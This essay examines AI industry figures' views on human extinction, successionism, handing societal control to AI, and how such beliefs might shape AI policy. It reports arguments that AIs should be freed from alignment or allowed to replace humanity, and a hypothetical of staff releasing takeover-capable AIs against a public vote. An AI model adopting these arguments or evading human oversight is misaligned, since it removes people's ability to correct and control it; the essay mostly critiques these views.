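# Technology leaders' views on human extinction and their influence over AI policy

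## What the concern is

In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an essay by the author David A. Price about AI researchers who would accept machines replacing humanity. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told Price that few people hold this belief but that they are "positioned in stations of great influence", Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

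Lanier's remark bears on a wider question about AI and government. Some of the people who build, fund or inspire advanced AI have said that it may kill everyone, and some have said that its replacing humanity would be acceptable. Governments that want to write rules for AI rely on the same industry for technical knowledge, and its companies pay for lobbyists and election campaigns. Critics worry that private beliefs about human survival could pass into public policy by this route. Spelled out, the worry is a chain of four links:

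1. A senior figure in AI holds an unusual view about human survival.
2. That view affects what the company builds and releases.
3. The company, or the person, influences government.
4. The resulting rules, or the lack of them, reflect the view.

Each link needs its own evidence. Companies in every industry lobby for commercial reasons, so the third link can hold even if no leader has unusual views about extinction, and evidence of heavy lobbying doesn't show that such views motivate it. The first two links would be dangerous even without the others, because a leader who was willing to gamble with human survival and ran a company able to do so would not need to lobby anyone. Government matters because it is the most obvious outside check on such a leader.

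### Two views that are easy to confuse

Extinction risk here means the chance that AI leads to the death of all human beings. In 2023 a group of AI technologists signed a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat this risk as a global priority, in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. A critical reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), quotes the statement and disputes that ranking. The claim that AI may kill everyone is a forecast, and the signatories plainly saw that outcome as a disaster worth preventing.

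"It would be acceptable if AI replaced us" is a value judgement, and a person can make it without thinking replacement likely. The usual name for this position is successionism: the view that AI may rightly take humanity's place, even if humans die out. Samuel (2026), in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, reports that successionists think it wrong to hold the machines back or even to align them. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims that people intend, and most AI companies say they are trying to do it.)

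The difference matters because the two views give people reasons to support opposite policies. If a bill required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them, someone who fears extinction would have a reason to support it, and perhaps to ask for a pause as well. A successionist who thinks humans should not restrain their AI successors would have a reason to oppose it. Anyone who groups both views as "extinction beliefs" will not be able to tell which policies a given leader is likely to support.

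These are only tendencies. A person who fears extinction may decide that it is safest for a careful company to build powerful AI first, and so end up racing. A successionist who cares which AI inherits the world might want some control over how companies build it. The fears have also spread outside the industry. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, describes the public alarm after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Merchant does not believe that AI will exterminate anybody, but thinks the idea may strengthen the movement against the big technology companies. The first view can therefore produce pressure for restraint, whether or not its forecast is right.

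Some people hold a position between the two. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recounts a conversation with an unnamed employee of a large AI lab who expects a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, to rule over humanity for good. The employee called this "not my preferred outcome" but much better than what he feared most, that everyone might die. He also thought that nobody could now stop superintelligence. The outcome he expected resembles a handover, in which society deliberately transfers its decisions to AI and humans stay alive, except that he saw little choice in the matter. His fear of extinction had not led him to campaign for limits. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on how such ideas spread, lists "inevitable" beside "desirable" and "heroic" among the ways successionist ideologies can present the replacement of humanity.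 A belief in inevitability may weaken support for regulation as much as enthusiasm does, because regulating something that is coming anyway seems pointless.

The term "existential risk" adds to the confusion. It often means extinction risk, but according to *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers that is hostile to the outlook it describes, the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed research centre, sometimes distinguished "x-risk" from "hx-risk". The first meant threats to Earth-originating intelligent life, including AIs, and the second meant threats to humans in particular. A future in which humanity vanishes and happy AIs fill the cosmos would be a disaster under the second definition but hardly one under the first. Two people can therefore both promise to reduce existential risk and disagree about whether human survival is essential.

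Émile Torres, a critic of the whole outlook, argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the term "AI successionism" covers only those who want a separate AI to displace humans. Torres says this obscures a larger group who want humans to turn themselves into a successor species, for instance by uploading their minds to computers. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist, a broad label that rests partly on the argument that ordinary humans would not last long beside such successors. Many of the people given this label would dispute that argument.

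Disputes over labels affect the first link, because claims that a leader holds one of these views can rest on very different kinds of evidence. The computer scientist Richard Sutton himself told the Wall Street Journal that if humans really were holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK" for them to go. For Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, Landymore cites the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection of an argument at a birthday party in 2015. In the case of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, Torres infers the end of the biological species from Amodei's writing about medical advances and the possible uploading of minds, but concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that the species should die out.

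The first link holds only if a person actually holds the view and is senior enough to matter. Sutton's is the best documented of these three cases, but Landymore notes that he does not make the decisions at any big technology firm. Attending an event is even weaker evidence. Samuel reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended a successionist symposium in New York in September 2025, along with people from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. But Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, attended in order to disagree.

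### From a view to a product

The companies at issue are mostly frontier developers, meaning those that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual American examples. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions or run a long task on a computer without separate training for each. Because the most capable models keep improving, lawmakers who want a fixed threshold for which companies their rules cover often base it on the amount of computing power used in training.

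Deployment decisions are a developer's choices about putting a model to use. The company decides whether, when and to whom to release it. It can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, which lets it watch for misuse and withdraw the model later. Or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, after which anyone can run a copy and the company cannot withdraw the model. The company also decides how much testing to do first, which requests the model should refuse, and whether its own staff may use the model before the public does. Its earlier choices about what to train and how much to spend on alignment limit which models it can deploy.

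The second link requires that a senior person's view changed at least one such choice. The person must have the authority to decide, or influence over somebody who does, and the company must have done something it would not have done under a leader with conventional opinions. Commercial pressure makes this hard to show, because a leader who welcomes successors to humanity and one who only wants to beat a rival to market may both release the same model in the same week.

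AI Frontiers makes the most direct argument for this link, and applies it to staff as well as chief executives. According to the essay, many influential employees of AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right action is the one that produces the greatest sum of wellbeing, no matter whose. If AIs turned out to be capable of far more wellbeing than humans, the theory would favour giving them the resources. The essay accepts that perhaps none of these employees would endorse human extinction, but argues that they might accept a risk of it if forced to choose. In its hypothetical example, the public votes to keep humans in control, but employees think the voters are wrong and release AIs capable of taking over. The essay documents people's friendships, marriages and past affiliations, but cites no actual release that went differently because of somebody's moral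 theory.

### From a company to the rules

In the United States, several bodies make rules for AI. Congress passes federal statutes, and the president can direct federal agencies by executive order. Agencies write and apply detailed rules under powers Congress has given them. The Commerce Department, for example, works on technical standards and export controls. State legislatures pass their own laws, but Congress can preempt them, meaning that a federal rule blocks state laws on the same subject. Courts settle the resulting disputes. A company that dislikes one body's rule can seek a different outcome from another.

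The European Union has a more centralised procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposes legislation. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, can amend it and must both agree to it. They passed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in 2024. An AI Office inside the Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities handle much of the rest. Standards organisations, whose committees include company engineers, turn broad legal duties into technical specifications.

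Officials in all these places need to know what the systems can do, and developers know most about that. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. The paper draws on the philosopher Thomas Metcalf, who lists fast innovation, the information gap between companies and regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms as features that make AI prone to undue influence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the process need not be corrupt, and treats frontier developers' power over the political system as one reason not to create a central AI regulator.

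Even language can show how close the government and technology leaders are. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" as the government's preferred term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order followed a White House summit where technology executives signed an accord of their own, Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. In federal documents, "Super Intelligence" now refers to AI in general, so it no longer distinguishes the far more powerful systems that the extinction debate is about.

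Access of this kind is enough for a weak version of the third link. The strong version requires that officials changed their position because of what the company or its leader did. The fourth link also requires that the resulting rule reflect the leader's view about human survival, and not merely the company's interest in lower costs. When no rule is adopted, the reason is especially hard to determine, since most bills fail whether or not anyone lobbies against them. Frontier developers also compete with other groups for officials' attention. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* names teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies among the established groups whose interests AI threatens, and they have lobbies too.

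### When influence counts as capture

People who discuss the last two links often speak of regulatory capture, and use the phrase loosely. *Law Proofing the Future* cites a definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó that covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. Nearly all lobbying fits that definition. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture more narrowly, as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers.

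Capture requires both industry influence and a bad policy outcome, so it does not include a bad AI law that a legislature writes by itself, or heavy lobbying that still ends in a good law for the public. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and even desirable, because regulators need companies' technical knowledge, so a meeting between a chief executive and a minister does not by itself prove capture. In early 2024, most of the policy experts they interviewed did not think capture had yet happened in US policy on general-purpose AI.

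The harmful outcome can be either strict rules or weak ones. In the classic account, which goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971, established firms welcome strict rules that keep rivals out, such as a licence that newcomers cannot afford. Later scholars added cases where an industry gets rules too weak to protect the public, or no rules. Wei and colleagues count both, and their examples also include regulators who don't enforce a law against particular companies, agencies without the money to do their work, and a poor federal policy that preempts state ones.

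Capture can push rules in either direction, so each side in the argument over AI regulation can accuse the other of it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, has compared campaigners for AI regulation to the coalition behind Prohibition in the 1920s, when sincere Baptists wanted alcohol banned and bootleggers stood to profit from the ban. It says the bootleggers usually win. The comparison is a fair warning about companies that talk of extinction and then ask governments to require licences. But a16z invests in AI companies and has a financial interest in light regulation, and Wei and colleagues list its statements among the accusations of capture that seem to serve the accuser.

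The first condition is harder to apply because someone has to define the public interest. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation, some of them in tension. People disagree even about the goal of human survival. Successionists reject it as an overriding aim, and people who think extinction from AI is far-fetched see rules to prevent it as a distraction from present harms.

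The definition of capture does not depend on what anyone believes about the future of humanity. A company with no opinion on the matter has captured policy if it blocks a sound safety law purely to save money. No capture has taken place when a chief executive who is terrified of extinction builds more cautiously as a result and persuades a legislature to require tests that do protect the public, even though the belief has passed through all four links of the chain.

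## Technologists who accept the replacement of humanity

People in technology who say they could accept the end of human dominance have at least three different futures in mind. Some expect independent AI systems to take over from humans much as children take over from their parents, and don't greatly mind whether humans survive. Some want humans to become something else, perhaps by moving their minds into computers. Others would keep humans alive and human, but let AI make society's decisions. Critics sometimes accuse people of wanting humans gone because of a remark about uploading minds or giving AI control of decisions, so it helps to quote each position in its holders' own words.

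### Replacement by independent AI

The idea that machines should succeed humanity is older than the companies that now build advanced AI. Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1987 that machines would grow from simple devices into "something transcending everything we know". Moravec thought people could take pride when these machines "refer to themselves as our descendants". He also expected human minds to move into machines, which would let people survive in some form.

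Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, in 2025, has defended replacement at greater length. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn through trial, error and reward. At a University of Toronto conference in 2023, he asked whether advanced AI systems must always be tools, or whether some might be more like citizens. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton thinks treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and that humans should not resist their rise. Sutton did not want freedom for every AI system, and gave self-driving vehicles as an exception.

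Sutton's favourite comparison is between AI and children. In extracts from David Price's Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether a parent would want a button that turns off a child who does the wrong thing. He also says there is nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that most species eventually go extinct.

In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, Sutton writes that people should avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety", for both AI and humans, and seek decentralised cooperation. In a speech in Shanghai in September 2025, he said that certain people and organisations stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Sutton still doesn't run a frontier developer, but Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he has co-founded a company, Oak Lab,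 to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

Daniel Faggella, a market researcher who organises meetings on the subject, talks of a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to take their place. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports the case he made at the New York symposium. Faggella thinks consciousness, the capacity for experience, may be the most precious thing in the universe. He compares it to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it at present. He asks why humans should stand in the way if AI could carry the flame much further and feel kinds of bliss that humans can't imagine. Over drinks afterwards, an unnamed researcher from a major AI company gave Samuel another reason, which was that the human spirit would live on in AIs trained on human writing, even if no humans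 did.

Samuel also counts effective accelerationism, or e/acc, as part of this current. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded the movement in 2022, has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Samuel infers that the investor Marc Andreessen has joined the movement because he has listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". Andreessen's 2023 manifesto is evidence against this, since Wright describes it as casting humanity as the rightful master of the cosmos.

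The evidence for the views of Larry Page, who once ran Google, is second-hand. In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Page making a "passionate" argument to Elon Musk that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining digital minds would be wrong. Musk gave his version to his biographer Walter Isaacson. According to a Business Insider report quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk answered that he was indeed pro-human. The word, more often spelled "speciesist", comes from animal ethics and means someone who favours their own species without good reason.

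Secondary reports disagree about when this happened. Business Insider places it at Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, and Samuel gives the same year, but the extracts from Price's essay give 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out. Page did not comment. Two people remember him taking this side and agree on the substance, but one of them, Musk, was his opponent in the quarrel and went on to co-found OpenAI as a rival to Google. The story is decent evidence of what Page argued at a party about a decade ago, but much weaker evidence of what he thinks today.

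### Sutton's argument, step by step

Of all these people, Sutton has given the argument that is easiest to test, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It has four premises:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
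4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". This forecast is milder than it may sound, because humans with AI enhancements count as successors and none of his premises implies that ordinary humans die.

Patel accepted all four premises, but they are open to doubt. The lack of a world government makes it harder to stop superintelligence, yet rival states have signed treaties against other technologies, such as biological weapons. Some of those states then cheated, which supports Sutton's argument. Intelligence does not always bring power among humans, although a gap as wide as the one Sutton expects might. A more powerful successor also need not get rid of its predecessor. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president who debated Sutton in 2023, said there were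 "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. The Neanderthals, who disappeared after modern humans spread into their territory, may be an exception. Sutton agreed with Agüera y Arcas and said that he wanted to avoid dominance.

Even if Sutton's forecast of succession is sound, that is no reason to welcome it, just as the inevitability of death is no reason to welcome death. He therefore also argues that succession would be good. Humans have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he says that building one would be a great success and would begin a new stage in the history of the universe. Plants, animals and humans reproduce by copying, without knowing how the copies work, whereas people design AIs, and those AIs will be able to design others. He ranks this change with the appearance of stars, planets and life. He thinks people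 can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring or as strangers, and he recommends taking pride in them. He also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him readier to accept change.

Patel did not think kinship was much reason to trust a successor. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about giving them power. The Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution both brought change, and a Russian who disliked the tsar would still have wanted to know which kind was coming. Parents try to give their children good values before the children come to power, and Patel thought people should do the same with AI.

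Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but offered his own principle that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". That principle fits badly with his forecast that succession is inevitable, because if people can't prevent succession by refusing it, their consent is a formality. The principle also conflicts with his 2023 advice not to resist succession, at least for people who don't want successors.

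### Three replies to the successionists

Samuel replies in Vox to Sutton's appeal to the universe's point of view. She argues that value does not come from "some cosmic vantage point" and is always value to someone. Humans are valuable to humans, so anyone who claims that a universe of superior AIs would be better needs to say for whom. The reply works well against Sutton, since the universe has no preferences, but less well against a successionist who says that the AIs themselves would benefit. If AIs can enjoy their lives, then their lives are valuable to someone too, and Samuel's principle gives no way to weigh their interests against ours. She writes that humans have always changed themselves, and she wants a humanism that helps people tell good changes from bad ones, not one that requires humanity to stay as it is.

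Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, disputes the charge of speciesism, arguing that beings with a right to life may defend it, however impressive the attacker. He imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. Alexander asks whether humanity should use a clever trick that could defeat them, and bets that even Page would side with the humans. He compares the case to Native Americans who did not want English colonists to wipe them out, and finds it very strange to call that preference racist.

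The case is convincing against the idea that the best minds should simply win, but it depends on the aliens' violence. If the aliens instead settled peacefully and humans had fewer and fewer children until no humans were left, it would no longer be obvious whose rights anybody had violated. Alexander sees this himself, and says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace humans by force. He imagines a future he calls optimistic, in which AIs and cyborgs fill the galaxy and remember humans fondly.

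Alexander also doubts that the successors would be conscious, and this may be the hardest objection for Faggella to answer. If AIs can think without being conscious, replacing humans with them would put out the flame that Faggella wants to spread. Alexander notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, that existing AIs have nothing similar, and that intelligence may not need consciousness. In his worst case, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, leaving no art, philosophy or conscious beings. Successionists reply that silicon and biology are merely different substrates and that a digital mind could be as conscious as a human one. They may be right, but if they are wrong the loss would be permanent, and nobody has a test that could settle the question beforehand.

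Alexander thinks that a successor worth having will not appear by default, and that making one would take the same work as making an AI people could trust to decide whether the future should belong to humans. He doesn't conclude that it must. If he is right, even successionists have reason to support alignment research, which many of them reject.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation for successionism. People who build something they fear could be disastrous feel a tension, and successionism is one way to relieve it. More commonly, they tell themselves that the good guys should get there first or that the risk is not so high. This may explain why the view appeals to some researchers, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

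### Turning humans into something else

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human biology. The transhumanists whom Samuel met wanted some version of humanity to continue, with much longer lives, sharper minds and eventually mind uploading. Torres counts this as a form of extinction, but accepts that its supporters want the new beings to be transformed versions of humans and that many of them reject replacement by a separate AI.

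Peter Thiel, one of Silicon Valley's most powerful investors, is the usual example. In June 2025, New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes the exchange. Thiel began with "Uh", said he didn't know, and twice started a sentence without finishing it. When Douthat remarked on the long hesitation, Thiel said the question had many others implicit in it. Douthat then asked whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said "Yes". He added that he wanted "more transformation" than a sex change offers, extending to a person's heart, mind and entire body. Wright interprets this as an incoherent blend of transhumanism and Orthodox Christian theology.

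Thiel's on-the-record remarks are good evidence that he wants radical changes to the human body and mind. They don't show that he wants humanity to end, because he said the opposite. He may have hesitated because he was wondering whether a radically altered descendant would still be human. That is a guess about his thoughts, but so are the darker readings of his pause.

How much transforming humanity differs from replacing it depends on an old puzzle about personal identity. If a computer runs a perfect copy of someone's mind after the body dies, some philosophers would say the person has survived, and others that the person is dead and a copy has taken over. On the second view, a species that uploaded itself would have caused its own extinction, leaving only copies of its members' minds.

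There is also a practical objection, since Alexander thinks humans and AIs will not merge by default. People have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops, and a chip that did arithmetic inside the head would be little better than a calculator in the hand. A real merger would mean rewiring every part of the brain. Even then, he argues, the human part would soon contribute nothing, as happened in chess. For about ten years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat the programs alone, but today the human adds nothing. If Alexander is right, merging with AI will not let people keep up with it.

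A biologist at the symposium told Samuel that AI should work out the best way to merge with humans, and that people should then let it control its own evolution. He expected only a select group of humans to make it through.

### Musk's "biological bootloader"

Musk has long been the best-known opponent of Page's reported view, so a post he wrote in October 2026 attracted a lot of attention. A bootloader is a small program that loads the main system when a computer starts. It then stops running but isn't necessarily deleted.

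*The Silicon Man*, an essay by Ginevra Davis in Arena Magazine, quotes a post Musk wrote in August 2014: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. In April 2025 he wrote that humanity increasingly appeared to be such a bootloader, but this time he didn't say what he hoped. Davis wondered whether he had given up, but also sensed something like awe in the later post.

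Musk wrote the 2026 post during a conversation about Trump's order to rename AI "Super Intelligence". *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Musk announced on X on 4 October that he preferred the new term, and that when a user asked about renaming his company SpaceXSI, he agreed to do it. Another user then pointed out that Musk had been calling it SI in 2014. Musk quoted that post and added that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces both posts, dated 5 October.

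Many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace humans. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote that the richest man in the world was "ready to replace humans with machines". Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, said that Musk's endgame was finally clear. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which competes with Musk's company and has faced a lawsuit from him, summarized the claim as saying that people are building a "successor species". Teslo was more tentative, writing that Musk "seems to now have made peace with this possibility". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) gives a milder reading, presenting the post as a recasting of his old warning by a man who still worries about AI safety.

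Musk said more about the subject two weeks later, in a podcast interview with Isaacson. Huxiu published a selection from the interview in Chinese translation as *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). In it, Musk says that the threat to human existence remains and that he has never denied it. He argues that no individual can stop the global race, so he would rather take part and try to steer. He wants AI to seek the truth and be curious about everything in the universe, so that it will find human civilisation worth keeping. According to the editors' summary, he also thinks that permanent human control is not feasible and that a superintelligence would treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve.

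Musk's tone has changed. In 2014 he hoped that humanity was not a bootloader, and in 2026 he described how a bootloader could succeed. But he didn't say in the post what happens to humans once superintelligence has reached the stars, and in the interview he seemed to expect them to survive without being in charge. His words can fairly be read as now accepting a subordinate role for humanity, but the claim that he accepts human extinction is an inference, and the interview is evidence against it.

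### Handing decisions to AI

A person can support handing power to AI and still oppose human extinction, because humans would live on under the AI's direction. Alexander has defended several versions of this idea, and Teslo believes he favours one titled "God". If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". *AI 2040*, a plan by Daniel Kokotajlo and other prominent members of the AI safety community, also ends with humans handing power to AIs they trust. In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Torres quotes, Alexander wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would mean "permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

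Supporters of handing control to AI usually argue by analogy with self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive less. Supporters extend this to government and say that if AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it would be irrational, or even wrong. But a society that has given an AI control of its army and economy may be unable to regain it, whereas a city can take self-driving cars off the road. The society would therefore need far better evidence beforehand than a safety record on familiar tasks.

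Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean under it, and at what point most of humanity would get to consent. Torres adds that supporters have thought too little about the transition, because most people would not want AIs to run the world. Torres estimates that about 8.3 billion people are opposed, which is the entire world population. No poll supports that figure, but it is a good question what would happen to those who refuse.

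### The dispute of November 2026

Within a few weeks, companies were quarreling publicly over handing control to AI. On 11 November Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, published the essay that opens with her conversation with an AI lab employee. She wrote that many people there regarded rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes, but that most people she had in mind wanted humanity to survive and that successionism did not seem common. She based this on conversations and published essays, and named no company whose staff held the successionist view.

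On 25 November, Axios reported that a consensus had formed "among some employees" of Anthropic that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that in many cases it should, provided this was safe (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). Mills attributed this to people familiar with internal discussions, but did not name them or say how many employees were involved. The report also mentioned a company slide from several years ago, revealed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had often publicly argued for human control, and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

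Mills relied on public remarks for Amodei's own views. Amodei told the New York Times in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems hand out resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", though he noted that their judgment could derive from human values. Mills also reported Amodei's statement that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

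Executives at rival companies had already spoken against handover, without naming Anthropic, and Mills presented their remarks as a rebuke. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, had written on X, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that he wanted people to have "agency over the future". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a New York Times conference the same month. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common in AI safety circles, but that not everyone who expected one thought it was good.

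Amodei replied on X the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was "absurd to suggest that I do". He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and society should never give up self-determination for the sake of efficiency or security. He compared the question to the old argument about autocracy, saying that a ruler without checks might decide faster but that this would not justify having one. Axios stood by its report and pointed out that it had covered Anthropic's response at length.

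Amodei thinks the report confused letting AI govern society with letting AI complete a task from beginning to end. He opposes the first and has mixed views on the second. He said automation is often desirable and can save lives, giving driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software as examples. He would slow or stop some uses that destroy jobs too quickly or let AI develop more powerful AI without enough supervision. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he also accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

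The report and the denial can both be true, because the reported consensus was among some of Anthropic's employees and Amodei spoke only for himself. He is the best authority on his own beliefs, but neither his word nor unnamed sources can settle what his staff say to one another. Everyone in the dispute also had something to gain. Wang and Altman compete with Anthropic, some AI leaders feared that talk of handover was feeding a public backlash, and Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only a week earlier.

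Amodei's distinction is clear for a car or a cancer drug but much less clear for some of his own earlier examples. An AI that decides how to share out an economy's resources is completing a task, but most people would also call that governing. A handover could also happen without a society deciding on one. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within twenty years people will no longer understand the financial and political systems around them. If machines took over enough tasks one at a time, voters could keep all their current formal powers and still be unable to use them.

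## What company leaders say about the risk of extinction

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all said that AI could lead to human extinction, or signed a statement to that effect. How strongly they emphasize the risk has varied considerably. Altman and Amodei sounded more optimistic as their companies grew, but in September 2026 both called for caution within two weeks of each other.

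### Early warnings and the 2023 statement

In February 2015, most of a year before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman opened a blog post by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he said in public that AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", and that there would be great companies in the meantime. The blog post is serious, though the June remark sounds like a joke. The Obsolete Newsletter quoted both in a December 2024 essay.

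Altman was more guarded in front of Congress. When he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read him his 2015 sentence and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and Altman talked about jobs in his answer. Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman hadn't told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world.

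Two weeks later he signed a much stronger statement, published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also signed it. The signatures are good evidence of their views, since each man endorsed the exact words in his own name. But the sentence includes no probability, date or policy. People who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and people who put it at one in two could both sign it, even if they disagreed about whether to build the technology.

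Colleagues at the same company could also differ. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed. His boss, Satya Nadella, told Wired the next month that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across the board.)

### Sunnier talk, 2023 to mid-2026

By November 2023 Altman was saying "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". His September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, didn't mention extinction, and the only drawback it specified was disruption to jobs. The following month Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go with AI, partly to counter his reputation as a "doomer", the industry's insult for people who expect catastrophe.

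The Obsolete Newsletter attributes the change mainly to new pressures from investors, lawyers and regulators, but allows that the executives may have changed their minds as they watched AI develop. The timing doesn't help decide between these explanations, because the companies grew at the same time as the technology advanced.

Neither man stopped warning altogether. In September 2025 an interviewer asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", insiders' term for the probability that AI destroys humanity. He said he hated the term, but that there was a 25% chance things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance they would go really, really well, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Later that year OpenAI said in a statement that superintelligence could bring "potentially catastrophic" risks without strong alignment and control, as Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’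 Superintelligence Risks* reports.

Musk has put his p(doom) as high as 20%. In July 2025, after his company xAI released a new model, he said that AI would most likely be good for people, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not be: "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." Being reconciled to a bad outcome is different from wanting it.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that he was optimistic about p(doom) but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Hassabis appeared on the same podcast that summer and declined to give a figure because it would imply a precision that nobody has, but he said the risk was not zero.

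In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei described powerful AI as a dangerous rite of passage for humanity, but urged readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant both treating doom as inevitable and thinking about the risks in a quasi-religious way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this frustrating. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he summed up the message as an admission that AI might kill everyone, combined with advice not to say so too plainly or propose anything too costly.

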